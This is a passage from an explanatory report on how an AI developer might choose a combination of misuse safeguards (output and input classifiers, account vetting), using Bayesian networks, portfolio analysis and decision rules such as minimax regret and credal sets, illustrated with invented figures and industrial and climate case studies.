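- **Exclusion.** Requiring z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 prevents the choice of two incompatible measures, such as a strict and a lenient setting of the same classifier.
- **Prerequisite.** Requiring z₁ ≤ z₂ allows the first measure only with the second, such as human review only with a classifier.
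- **Risk limit.** The probability of a specified outcome must stay below a ceiling.

Żebrowski, Couce-Vieira and Mancuso, in *A Bayesian Framework for the Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Cyber Threats*, explain why a risk limit can be useful. Minimising expected harm may favour measures against frequent minor incidents and leave a rare catastrophe unaddressed. In their electricity-grid example, an operator could require at most a 0.5% chance that an attack disconnects 50 megawatts or more.

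Among the combinations that remain, one dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The developer can discard any dominated combination without deciding how to weigh the objectives. If the objectives are low expected harm and low cost, five combinations in the example are undominated with the common cause: none, B, AB, BC and ABC. B dominates A, and BC dominates AC, because each costs the same as the one it dominates and stops more attempts. B also dominates C, which costs more and leaves more harm.

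To summarise the survivors, Mancuso and colleagues use the core index, which is the share of non-dominated combinations that contain a given measure. A measure with an index of 1 belongs in any sensible choice, and a measure with an index of 0 belongs in none. Suppose the developer requires expected harm to be at most 30 per serious attempt:

| | Non-dominated combinations | Core index of A | Core index of B | Core index of C |
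|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | AB, ABC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Common cause | BC, ABC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With independent misses, the two classifiers are essential and account vetting is optional. With the common cause, C becomes essential and A becomes optional.

Values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret, because the index counts every surviving combination equally, including poor ones. Without the limit on harm, A and C each have an index of only 0.4 with the common cause, although the combination with the lowest expected loss contains both.

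### Results in industrial safety

In the airlock study, Mancuso and colleagues found that choosing whole portfolios left considerably less risk than following importance measures, at several levels of cost.

Mancuso and colleagues later studied a 2006 explosion at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois. A faulty temperature control let a tank of solvent boil, a broken fan belt stopped the ventilation, and the vapour caught fire, killing one person and injuring two. They considered 18 safety measures with illustrative costs and minimised the expected harm at several moments after the vapour began to spread. With a budget of €600,000, only three portfolios were non-dominated.

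All three portfolios contained the same five measures, including condition monitoring for the fan belt and quick-response sprinklers. They differed in the improvement to one valve and the type of gas alarm. One of the two cheapest portfolios also had the lowest expected harm at every moment except the start, when its harm was at most 0.45% higher than the others'. The analysis therefore settled most of the decision and left two fairly minor choices to the plant's engineers.

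*Using Portfolio Decision Analysis to Select Reinforcement Actions in Infrastructure Networks* (De la Barra, Salo and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to the switches at a railway station to find which reinforcements would keep the most traffic moving for each budget.

These comparisons rely on the researchers' own models. They show that searching whole combinations finds better choices if the probabilities are right, but they are not evidence for those probabilities.

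### Searching without trying everything

The 18 measures in the factory study allow 262,144 combinations, but finding the non-dominated ones took only about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The algorithm starts with no measures and adds them one at a time in a fixed order. It keeps each combination that is within budget and that no earlier one dominates, and deletes any earlier ones that the new combination dominates. When a combination exceeds the budget and no later addition could bring it back within budget, the algorithm skips every combination that would extend it, goes back a step and tries the next measure.

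An example in *Risk-based Selection of Mitigation Strategies for Cybersecurity of Electric Power Systems* (Mancuso, Żebrowski and Couce Vieira, 2019) has ten measures and a budget of 100. The first three measures cost 30, 40 and 30, so together they use the whole budget. The algorithm can therefore skip all 127 combinations that add any of the other seven to those three.

The search slows down when the budget is generous, because few branches exceed it. Żebrowski and colleagues report that a standard laptop can handle up to about 40 measures. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, so for larger problems Mancuso and colleagues suggest dividing the system into parts. That would be risky for safeguards that can fail from a common cause, because two classifiers in different parts would appear independent.

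A developer who includes cost in the loss, as in the example, can reject some combinations without computing their joint miss rates, even without a budget. Expected harm is never negative, so a combination that costs more than the lowest expected loss found so far cannot be the best. With independent misses, A and B together have an expected loss of 17, so the developer can reject the full set, which costs 18. With the common cause, the best pair has an expected loss of 35. The full set costs less than that, so the developer has to compute its joint miss rate, and it turns out to be better than the pair.

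### An independence assumption in the calculation

A developer can draw a common cause correctly in a diagram but still leave out its effect when calculating probabilities. To find the probability of an event, Mancuso and colleagues multiply its conditional probability under each combination of its parents' states by the separate probabilities of those states, and add up the results. They justify this by the parents' conditional independence. But multiplying the separate probabilities is valid only if the parents are unconditionally independent, and parents with a common cause generally are not.

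In the example, the parents of "the attempt gets through" include the two classifiers' misses, which both depend on T, the type of attempt. The formula averages each classifier's miss rate over T, giving 0.11 and 0.10, and then multiplies the two to get 0.011. The developer has added T to the network and filled in its tables, but gets the same joint miss rate as before and again decides C is not worth buying.

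Exact inference holds T fixed while multiplying, then averages over T, as in the calculation that gave 0.038. Variable elimination, a standard method, does this efficiently in larger networks. It sums over each quantity only after multiplying together all the tables that include that quantity. The method becomes slow when many quantities depend closely on one another, but it takes a fraction of a second on a network for a few safeguards.

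The same problem appears in the cybersecurity work. Żebrowski and colleagues merged diagrams of different attacks on electricity meters because the attacks shared steps, such as stealing the credentials needed to disconnect customers. They give the correct formula for the whole network, but then multiply the parent nodes' separate probabilities, citing d-separation. D-separation does not justify this step because the state of the shared cause is unknown.

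A small network in the talk by Mancuso and colleagues shows the size of the error. Event X has a probability of 0.4 and makes event Y more likely, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Y therefore has an overall probability of 0.38. A third event, Z, has a probability of 0.9 if both occur, 0.6 after X alone, 0.2 after Y alone and 0 otherwise. The two calculations are:

| Method | Calculation | Probability of Z |
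|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate probabilities | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.38 | 0.331 |
| Exact inference | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.348 |

The slides show the formula for the first method but the answer from the second. The software presumably calculated the answer correctly. The factory study also computed its probabilities with GeNIe, an established program for Bayesian networks, so the error in the printed formula probably did not affect the results. Someone who writes new code from the formula could reproduce the error.

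The error is 5% in this network, but in the safeguard example the wrong method understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 3.5. A developer can check any program by entering two safeguards that always miss the same tenth of attempts. The joint miss rate should be 0.10, but a program that multiplies separate probabilities will return 0.01.

### When greedy selection is good enough

Greedy selection adds one safeguard at a time and recalculates the value of the remaining safeguards after each choice, which a fixed list does not do. With the common cause and room for two safeguards, it starts with B, which leaves an expected harm of 100. Adding A would reduce that to 38 and adding C to 20, so greedy selection adds C and finds the best pair.

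Greedy selection tends to work well when returns diminish, meaning that each safeguard prevents no more harm in a larger stack than in a smaller one. Returns diminish whenever safeguards do not affect how the others work, however strongly their misses are correlated, because a new safeguard can only help with attempts that all the others miss, and adding safeguards never increases the number of those attempts. For problems of this kind, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedily choosing a fixed number of items achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit. For two items, the guarantee is 75%.

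That guarantee is weak for safety, where the remaining harm matters most. B and C together stop 98% of attempts. Three-quarters of that is 73.5%, so a greedily chosen pair could let through 26.5% of attempts instead of 2% and still meet the guarantee. Greedy selection usually does much better than this.

Greedy selection can also fail when safeguards differ in cost. Suppose a developer with a budget of 15 chooses whichever safeguard prevents the most harm per unit of cost. Once the developer has chosen B, adding A would prevent another 62 units of harm at a cost of 3, or about 21 per unit of cost, while adding C would prevent another 80 at a cost of 12, or about 7 per unit. The developer buys A, can no longer afford C, and ends up with the same inferior pair as the ranked list.

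Greedy selection can fail when safeguards interact. In a hypothetical example, banning accounts alone stops only 2% of attempts because banned users open new ones, and identity checks alone stop only 2% because nobody acts on the results. Together they stop 60%. Greedy selection would choose any other safeguard that stopped 3% ahead of either one. If the developer knows about the interaction, it can enter the pair as a single option. Simple greedy selection also never removes a safeguard it has already chosen, even if a later one makes it less effective.

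A dozen safeguards form only 4,096 combinations, so a computer can easily check them all and greedy selection saves little. But if the safeguards change what the others receive and each combination needs its own test, greedy selection can reduce the number of tests from 4,095 to at most 78. It is least reliable in such cases, however. A reasonable compromise is to use it to find a few candidates, then test each candidate with one safeguard removed or exchanged.

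### Running costs and false refusals

The cost of 3 for A includes both false refusals and running costs. Suppose there are 100,000 legitimate requests for every serious attempt, and A wrongly refuses one in 10,000 of those requests, or ten per serious attempt. If each false refusal causes a loss of 0.2, the ten cause a loss of 2, and a running cost of 1 brings the total to 3. Suppose B has the same figures. All of these figures are invented, but they add up to the costs in the example.

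Adding the costs of A and B counts some false refusals twice:

false refusals by A and B = refusals by A + refusals by B − requests that both would refuse.

If A also refuses half of the legitimate requests that B wrongly refuses, the pair causes 15 false refusals per serious attempt instead of 20, and its cost is 5 instead of 6. Overlap between safeguards therefore reduces cost when they wrongly refuse the same legitimate requests, although it increases harm when they miss the same attacks. The two kinds of overlap may differ greatly in size, so the network needs separate nodes for false refusals, with their own common causes, such as whether a request is about biology.

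Adding up each safeguard's false refusals can also underestimate the total, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack refused harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The developer therefore has to measure false refusals on the assembled stack, as it does joint misses. False refusals are easier to measure because legitimate requests are plentiful. Staff can run a large sample of ordinary traffic through each leading combination and check the requests it blocks.

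Such a test could change the decision. With the common cause, the full set has an expected loss 9.4 lower than B and C alone. If running A alongside the others caused more than 47 false refusals per serious attempt beyond those already counted, B and C would be the better choice.

The running cost of a combination may not equal the sum of its safeguards' running costs either. Two classifiers can share servers, and one team can review the cases that both flag. But a second classifier may flag so many cases that the team needs more staff or reviews them less carefully. If reviews become less careful, the miss node for human review needs an arrow from the decision node.

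All these costs also depend on how common serious attempts are, because the developer spreads the total cost over them. If serious attempts were less than about 40% as common as assumed, C would cost more than 30.4 per attempt, which is more than the harm it prevents when added to A and B. The two classifiers alone would then be best, even with the common cause.

Some developers may be unable to agree on how much a false refusal matters compared with a successful attack. Żebrowski and colleagues faced a similar problem with attacks on the grid, which can endanger workers and the public as well as cost money. They kept seven kinds of impact as separate objectives instead of converting them into one score. A developer could likewise treat expected harm, false refusals and running cost as three objectives and discard only the dominated combinations. This would usually leave more combinations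 than a single score would, and someone would still have to choose among them.

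## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be settled

Whether to add account vetting to A and B depends on whether the two classifiers share the common cause. If a developer's staff cannot agree on that, they have no single set of probability tables to put into the network, and so no single ranking of the combinations. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose anyway, and in the example they lead to different combinations.

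### Three possible worlds

Suppose some of the staff fear a third possibility, nested misses. Attempts would then differ only in skill: 20% are good enough to get past C, 11% also get past A, and the best 10% get past all three. Adding safeguards to B would stop nothing more, so a combination is only as good as its best member, and its joint miss rate sits at the upper limit of the Fréchet bounds. The expected losses, still from invented figures, are:

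| Combination | Independent misses | Common cause | Nested misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| A and B | 17 | 44 | 106 |
| B and C | 35 | 35 | 115 |
| A and C | 37 | 37 | 125 |
| A, B and C | 20.2 | 25.6 | 118 |

Complete nesting is an extreme assumption, but Yang's pairs of AI judges came fairly close to it on another team's code.

Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on discarding dominated options. Across the three worlds, only B, AB, BC and ABC are undominated. Choosing among these four is harder, but all of them contain B, the output classifier, which gives it a core index of 1. The developer can therefore start work on B while the argument about A and C goes on.

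### Averaging over the worlds

The Bayesian answer is to give each world a probability and choose the combination with the lowest average loss:

average loss = sum over worlds w of P(w) × expected loss in w.

To represent this, the network needs one more node, for the world, with arrows to the three misses. If the developer sets nested misses aside and has a credence of 0.10 in the common cause, AB averages 19.7 and ABC 20.7. At a credence of 0.20, which the developer reached after five joint misses in 200 tests, AB averages 22.4 and ABC 21.3. A modest test result would therefore be enough to justify adding account vetting.

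Giving every world the same probability is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the worlds are divided. With three worlds at a third each, ABC, at 54.6, is better than AB, at 55.7. But someone could equally well describe nested misses as two worlds, one in which attackers forge their credentials and one in which they steal them. Each of the four worlds would then get a quarter, and AB, at 68.3, would be better than ABC, at 70.5, although nothing about the attackers has changed.

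Climate scientists have a similar problem, with several dozen modelling groups and no agreed way to rank their models. They usually combine the projections into one, partly because averaged estimates of past climate change have been more accurate than the typical model. Manski points out that this may follow from algebra alone. If two models predict 1 and 3 and the truth is 10, their squared errors average 65, while the squared error of their average prediction is 64, even though both predictions are far from the truth. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make a related point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that when data are missing, researchers who put a prior over the possible explanations commonly have little credible basis for choosing it.

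Someone who averages need not defend an exact prior, though. ABC beats AB whenever

18.4 × P(common cause) > 3.2 × P(independent) + 12 × P(nested),

so the staff have to agree only on which side of this line they stand. If they all rule out nested misses, ABC is better for any probability of the common cause above 15%. Colleagues with quite different priors may find that they want the same combination.

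### Credal networks

When their priors fall on both sides of the line, the developer can keep all of them as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. A credal network is a Bayesian network in which credal sets replace some of the probability tables. *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, 2008) treats it as a set of Bayesian networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of opinions, which is close to the actual situation of a company deciding on a release.

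Suppose the committee agrees that the common cause has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, and nested misses a probability of at most 0.1. The expected loss then ranges from 19.7 to 42.1 for AB, from 35 to 43 for BC and from 20.7 to 33.2 for ABC, while B's stays at 103. The extremes occur at the corners of the credal set, so the developer can run an ordinary network once for each world and mix the results. Larger networks with many uncertain tables have many more corners, and Antonucci notes that updating on evidence becomes hard even for relatively simple graphs.

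The ranges also have to vary together. If the developer set separate ranges for the tables of A's misses and C's misses, the credal set would include networks that nobody on the committee believes in. The extra node for the world avoids this because each of its states specifies a complete set of tables.

A credal set can be so wide that evidence does not change it. If the committee allows every probability of a common cause from 0 to 1, the five joint misses in 200 tests leave the range at 0 to 1, whereas a range of 0.05 to 0.30 would move to between 0.10 and 0.49. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this lack of change belief inertia. It quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who was untroubled by it because he considered complete ignorance a rather trivial state and models of it not much use in practice. Committee members who want the test results to change their range therefore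 have to start with a narrower one.

Antonucci used credal networks to infer the aim of aircraft entering a no-fly area and to assess the hazard from debris flows in Switzerland. Some points on the hazard map fell in the lowest risk class, but at others the network could not rule out a higher class. Reporting that uncertainty is honest, but a local official still has to decide whether to build a barrier.

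### Worst-case loss, maximality and E-admissibility

The most cautious rule is to choose the combination whose highest expected loss across the credal set is lowest. If the committee cannot exclude any prior, the highest losses are those for nested misses, where adding A or C to B only adds their cost. The rule then selects B alone, with a highest expected loss of 103. If the committee accepts the narrower limits above, it selects ABC, at 33.2.

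*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes the rule as the best play in a game against nature, where nature chooses the most harmful distribution. Attackers, unlike nature, do try to cause harm, so the rule's pessimism is more reasonable for safeguards than for the weather. B is still hard to accept, because attackers can exploit overlap in what the safeguards miss only if that overlap exists. Compared with ABC, B saves 15 if misses are nested and costs an extra 83 or 77 otherwise. The developer would give up protection that probably works because of one scenario in which it doesn't.

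Maximality is less strict, since the developer discards a combination only if some other combination has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. With no limits on the priors, this leaves B, AB, BC and ABC. With the narrower limits, it leaves AB and ABC, so rough agreement about the probabilities narrows the dispute to whether account vetting is worth adding.

The maximality test uses the difference between two combinations, because their ranges can overlap even when one is always better. With the narrower limits, BC ranges from 35 to 43 and AC from 37 to 45.8, yet BC is better in every world. Troffaes suggests comparing whole ranges first, then applying the maximality test to the options that remain. For eight options, the first step takes 16 calculations instead of 56.

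E-admissibility is stricter than maximality. It keeps only the combinations that have the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. Without limits on the priors, AB and ABC qualify, and B qualifies only if nested misses have a probability of at least 0.95. BC never qualifies, although no single combination beats it in all three worlds. Tossing a fair coin between AB and ABC gives expected losses of 18.6, 34.8 and 112 in the three worlds, each lower than BC's loss in the same world. So under any prior, at least one of AB and ABC is better than BC.

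Troffaes gives a similar case with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whichever side comes up. It has the best worst case and is acceptable under maximality, but it is not the best bet at any probability of heads. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an average of 2.40 whichever side comes up. Troffaes counts this as an advantage of E-admissibility, which rejects the 2.35 bet, but says the choice of rule depends on the decision maker's goals. The argument is weaker for a company that would never choose its safeguards at random, and for such a company BC is a defensible compromise.

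Rules that leave several options open can lead to poor choices when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone with no idea of the bias may refuse each bet on its own, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that no rule for credal sets forbids refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this. A developer runs a similar risk if it decides on A at one meeting and C at the next, which is another reason to decide on whole combinations.

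### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage discussed a different rule in 1951. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the state of the world that obtains:

regret of a combination in world w = its expected loss in w − the lowest expected loss of any combination in w.

The developer finds the largest regret for each combination and chooses the combination for which it is smallest.

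| Combination | Independent misses | Common cause | Nested misses | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 86 | 77.4 | 0 | 86 |
| A and B | 0 | 18.4 | 3 | 18.4 |
| B and C | 18 | 9.4 | 12 | 18 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

ABC has the smallest maximum regret. The nested world no longer dominates the decision, because every combination does badly there and regret leaves out unavoidable losses. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as a main attraction of the rule. They also compared it with the worst-case rule on problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. The difference is small, and the costs in real decisions are not drawn at random.

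Regret is usually criticized for depending on which options are on the list. Suppose a manager who prefers BC persuades the committee to remove AB from the list. The lowest available loss with independent misses rises from 17 to 20.2, so BC's maximum regret falls from 18 to 14.8, while ABC's stays at 15. The committee now chooses BC over ABC, although it would not have deployed AB in either case. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing an option never reverses the order of the others under the worst-case rule. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for infrastructure contracts could exploit the regret rule by submitting projects that change the ranking of other projects.

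Defenders of minimax regret can answer that AB was relevant, because it was the best option in one of the worlds and showed how much was at stake there. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a weaker condition from the economist Jörg Stoye, which says that adding options that are never strictly the best in any world must not change the choice among the existing ones. Minimax regret meets this condition, so, according to *Maximin Safety* (2015), nobody can sway the decision by adding a dominated option as a decoy. A developer can also limit the problem by listing every combination and setting that it could really deploy. This is easier for a few safeguards than for power lines that rival firms propose.

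The list of worlds matters at least as much. Without the nested-misses world, the worst-case rule and minimax regret both lead to ABC. Adding it changes the worst-case choice to B. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios, and this example supports that conclusion.

When the developer can divide its users, minimising maximum regret can also favour applying a safeguard to only some of them. Manski shows that a planner who is unsure which of two medical treatments is better would minimise maximum regret by giving each treatment to some of the patients. If the developer ran AB on every account and added C for a random half of them, maximum regret would fall from 15 to about 9. But splitting accounts is less reliable than splitting patients, because attackers could keep opening accounts until one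 landed in the half without vetting.

### Info-gap

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is for people who have a best estimate but do not know how far to trust it. They set a requirement the decision must meet, then work out how wrong the estimate could be before each option fails to meet it. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the developer requires an expected loss of at most 50. It takes one world as its best estimate and allows a share h of the probability to move to any of the three worlds. For a combination that meets the requirement under the best estimate, the largest tolerable h is

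h = (50 − loss in the best-estimate world) / (loss in the worst world − loss in the best-estimate world).

| Combination | Tolerable h if the best estimate is independent misses | Tolerable h if it is the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A, B and C | 0.30 | 0.26 |

B alone never meets the requirement. An engineer may find these figures easier to discuss than a prior, because they resemble a safety margin.

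The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, argues that info-gap is a worst-case analysis around one estimate, and that under severe uncertainty the truth may be far from that estimate. In the table, for example, AB is the most robust combination if the developer starts from independence, but the least robust of the three if it starts from the common cause. The result also depends on the requirement, since AB would be the most robust from either starting point if the developer could accept a loss of 100. Defenders reply that people usually have an estimate worth starting from, and that they can repeat the analysis with other estimates. In this example, repeating it brings back the disagreement the developer was trying to avoid.

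### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, whose definition of deep uncertainty appears in the first section, helped develop Robust Decision Making at RAND. Analysts using it begin with the options instead of a forecast. They calculate how each option performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. They use these conditions to improve the options and repeat the process. The final results describe when each option fails, and the people responsible decide which of those conditions they are prepared to risk.

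Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) ran this kind of search for electricity policy in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*. They varied technology costs, demand, construction times and other inputs to a model covering 71 regions. The model is slow, so they trained emulators (fast statistical approximations of it) to test policy packages for India in thousands of scenarios. Packages that included a partial phase-out of fossil fuels were more robust to the main uncertainties, though long construction times still hindered them. A network for a few safeguards runs fast enough that it doesn't need emulators.

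For account vetting, the search has a simple result. C costs 12 and a successful attack costs 1,000, so adding C to AB pays only if it stops more than 1.2% of all attempts after both classifiers have missed them. If A and B keep their miss rates within each group, and C still misses 20% of ordinary attempts, the condition depends on two disputed quantities:

| Novel attempts as a share of the total | C is worth adding if it misses fewer than |
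|---|---|
| 5% | 43% of novel attempts |
| 10% | 71% of novel attempts |
| 30% | 90% of novel attempts |

The case for using B alone is much narrower, because adding A is worthwhile unless A stops fewer than 3% of the attempts that B misses. A committee member who wants B alone therefore has to defend the claim that the two classifiers overlap this much, which testers can check.

Analysts still have to choose the ranges to search and decide what counts as failure. The share of scenarios in which an option fails mostly reflects those ranges, but readers may mistake it for the option's probability of failing. The method also does not choose an option. Its advocates consider this a merit because people then argue about which failures the company can accept rather than whose probabilities are right. A committee deciding on a release next week might prefer a rule that chooses for it.

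### Whether refusing a prior hides one

A Bayesian can object that all these alternatives to averaging implicitly assume probabilities. Whoever deploys B alone is acting as though nested misses were at least 95% likely, and would do better to state that belief openly than to arrive at it through a rule that supposedly needs no probabilities. The theory behind this objection, as Anderson and Zachary summarise it, is that any rule that does not imply probabilities for the scenarios will sometimes violate a condition that seems appropriate for rational choice. The switch from ABC to BC after AB is removed is an example.

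The objection is strong against B but much weaker against ABC, which is the best choice under a wide range of priors. Committee members who accept an inequality can agree on ABC while disagreeing about everything else. No prior supports BC, so choosing it can't conceal one, though a Bayesian would consider the lack of a supporting prior even worse. Manski concedes that when several options are undominated, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. A planner who accepted one theory and rejected the others could claim optimality, but Manski thinks the claim would be fragile.

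A developer can use the objection as a check. After choosing a combination by one of these rules, it can calculate which priors would justify the choice and ask whether anyone on the committee holds one of them. If nobody does, as would probably be the case with B, either the rule is too cautious or the list of worlds includes one that nobody takes seriously.

### Use in climate policy, energy and AI

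Climate researchers have gone furthest in applying minimax regret to competing models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines published accounts of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 model structures. It calculates the best policy for each structure, then tests each policy in all 100 structures.

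The minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest maximum regret, cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, with every structure given equal probability, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies, it reaches as much as 5°C.

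The result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and up to fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Most of the highest regrets arose in structures where warming does lasting harm to economic growth, an assumption that economists still dispute. A reader who rejects those structures has reason to doubt the 2050 date, much as someone who rejects nested misses has reason to doubt the choice of B. But Rennels and colleagues found the same date when they minimised average regret instead of maximum regret, so the result does not depend on the single worst case.

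Each of their candidates was the best policy for one particular structure. A compromise that was second best for every structure would not have been on the list, even though it might have had a smaller maximum regret. In the safeguards example without AB, BC has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best combination in any of the three worlds.

Electricity planners in Britain have used the rule for real investments, under the name Least Worst Regret. The system operator, NESO, has historically used it to choose reinforcements to the transmission network. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews NESO's analysis, calls the rule NESO's usual criterion for deciding how much generating capacity to procure. In 2025, NESO added a risk premium to the result, with the panel's support. For the network, NESO is replacing its range of near-term scenarios with a single planned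 pathway, which leaves few scenarios across which to compare regret. A project at NESO has proposed using robust Bayesian analysis instead, which tests a decision against a range of priors and so resembles the use of a credal set.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of Robust Decision Making for governments. Experts would rate each capability a government might need in a crisis, such as containing a deployed model, against eight scenarios for each of four threats. Officials could then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. In a pilot, most of the rules gave nearly the same order of priorities, with coordination among institutions and joint international action near the top. If that held up, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities,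 with no more than two ratings each, and the paper treats the ranking as tentative. A developer choosing among A, B and C would have to settle its attitude to risk first, because the worst-case rule and minimax regret lead to different choices.

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) proposes regret thresholds as safety requirements for AI agents in settings such as elderly care. The agent would carry on as normal, reason more carefully or refer the matter to a person, depending on the assessed risk. This "cognitive regret" indicates how risky a decision is, whereas Savage's regret compares a choice with the best available option. The thresholds also govern what an agent does in a given situation, not which safeguards a company buys.

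No AI developer or regulator appears to have said publicly that it chooses safeguards by worst-case expected loss, minimax regret or any of the other rules in this section, though some may use them internally.

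## Checking the ranking and deciding what to measure next

Every rule for choosing a combination uses numbers and arrows that somebody supplied, so the developer should find out which of them the choice depends on before acting on it. The checks here use only two of the three worlds, independent misses and the common cause. With a credence of 0.10 in the common cause, A and B together have an expected loss of 19.7, and the full set, which adds account vetting (C), has 20.7, so the developer would choose A and B by a margin of only 1.0.

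### Varying the inputs

The simplest check is to change one input at a time until a different combination comes out best. The value at which this happens is the break-even point. Leaving out C costs the developer 18.4 if there is a common cause, and adding it wastes 3.2 if there isn't, so the break-even credence is

3.2 / (3.2 + 18.4) = 0.148.

The same method gives a break-even point for the other inputs:

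| Input | Assumed value | Choice changes at | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the common cause | 0.10 | above 0.148 | A, B and C |
| Loss from a successful attack | 1,000 | above 1,095 | A, B and C |
| Cost of C | 12 | below 10.96 | A, B and C |
| C's miss rate on all attempts | 0.20 | below 0.124 | A, B and C |
| C's miss rate on novel attempts only | 0.20 | no value | – |
| Cost of A | 3 | above 18.3 | B and C |

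The ranking fails this check if the choice changes within the range that the team considers plausible. It fails here because nobody knows the loss from a successful attack to within 10%, so the developer should report a near tie between the two combinations instead of a winner. C's miss rate on novel attempts can't change the choice by itself. Even if C caught every novel attempt, the full set would have an expected loss of 20.0, still above 19.7.

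Changing one input at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. A 5% rise in the loss from an attack would not change the choice, and neither would a 5% fall in the cost of C, but both together would.

People can often compare a break-even point with what they already know. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of checking X-ray images of welds: a human inspector, an image classifier, and a hybrid in which the inspector reviews any weld the classifier marks as seriously flawed. If the three kinds of flaw were equally common, the hybrid was cheapest only when more than about 84.5% of welds were sound. A site manager could check that figure against past records.

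### Varying the arrows

The developer should also check whether adding or removing arrows changes the choice. One arrow to try runs from the decision to T, the type of attempt, because attackers may adapt to the safeguards they face. Suppose that, if the common cause exists, attackers who face A and B respond by using novel methods in 30% of attempts, with or without C. The break-even credence then falls from 0.148 to 0.04, and the full set becomes the better choice at a credence of 0.10.

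The number of states in T also affects the result. Suppose novel attempts come in two equally common kinds, one that A misses 95% of the time and B 85%, and another that A misses 35% of the time and B 25%. The averages are still 65% and 55%, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.038 to 0.047 and the break-even credence falls to 0.11. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to show that such simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand. A two-state T narrowly passes that test here, because the choice stays the same at a credence of 0.10.

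Data can also show that leaving out an arrow was a mistake. If there is no arrow between A's misses and B's misses, about 36 of every 100 novel attempts should get past both A and B. If 50 did, T would not account for all of the dependence between them, and the network would need another common cause. *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions* offers a way to make such comparisons for networks whose structure came from experts. The worst outcome of this check is finding that the ranking depends on an arrow that nobody has evidence for or against.

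### Testing the assembled stack

Next, the developer should run the safeguards together on attempts that were not used to fill in the tables. The network implies that, out of 1,000 representative attempts, about two will get past A, B and C if the safeguards miss independently, and about eight if their misses have a common cause.

If 20 got through, neither case would explain the result. The most likely reason would be that C misses about half of the attempts that get past both classifiers. If so, B and C would be a better choice than the full set. The developer would not discover this by updating the credence, and so has to add a new case to the network.

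Two errors can also cancel out and leave the joint miss rate correct. If A missed fewer attempts than assumed but its misses overlapped more with B's, the joint miss rate might look right until someone changed one of the classifiers. The developer should therefore also compare each safeguard's own miss rate with the network's estimate.

### Letting outsiders attack the assumptions

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invite outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the argument, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Unlike ordinary red-teamers, who attack the model, these reviewers might ask what happens to C if criminals buy accounts that have already passed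 vetting.

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest deciding which defeater to investigate first by considering how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. A network helps the developer judge the effect on confidence, because they can assume the defeater is right, rerun the calculation and see whether the choice changes.

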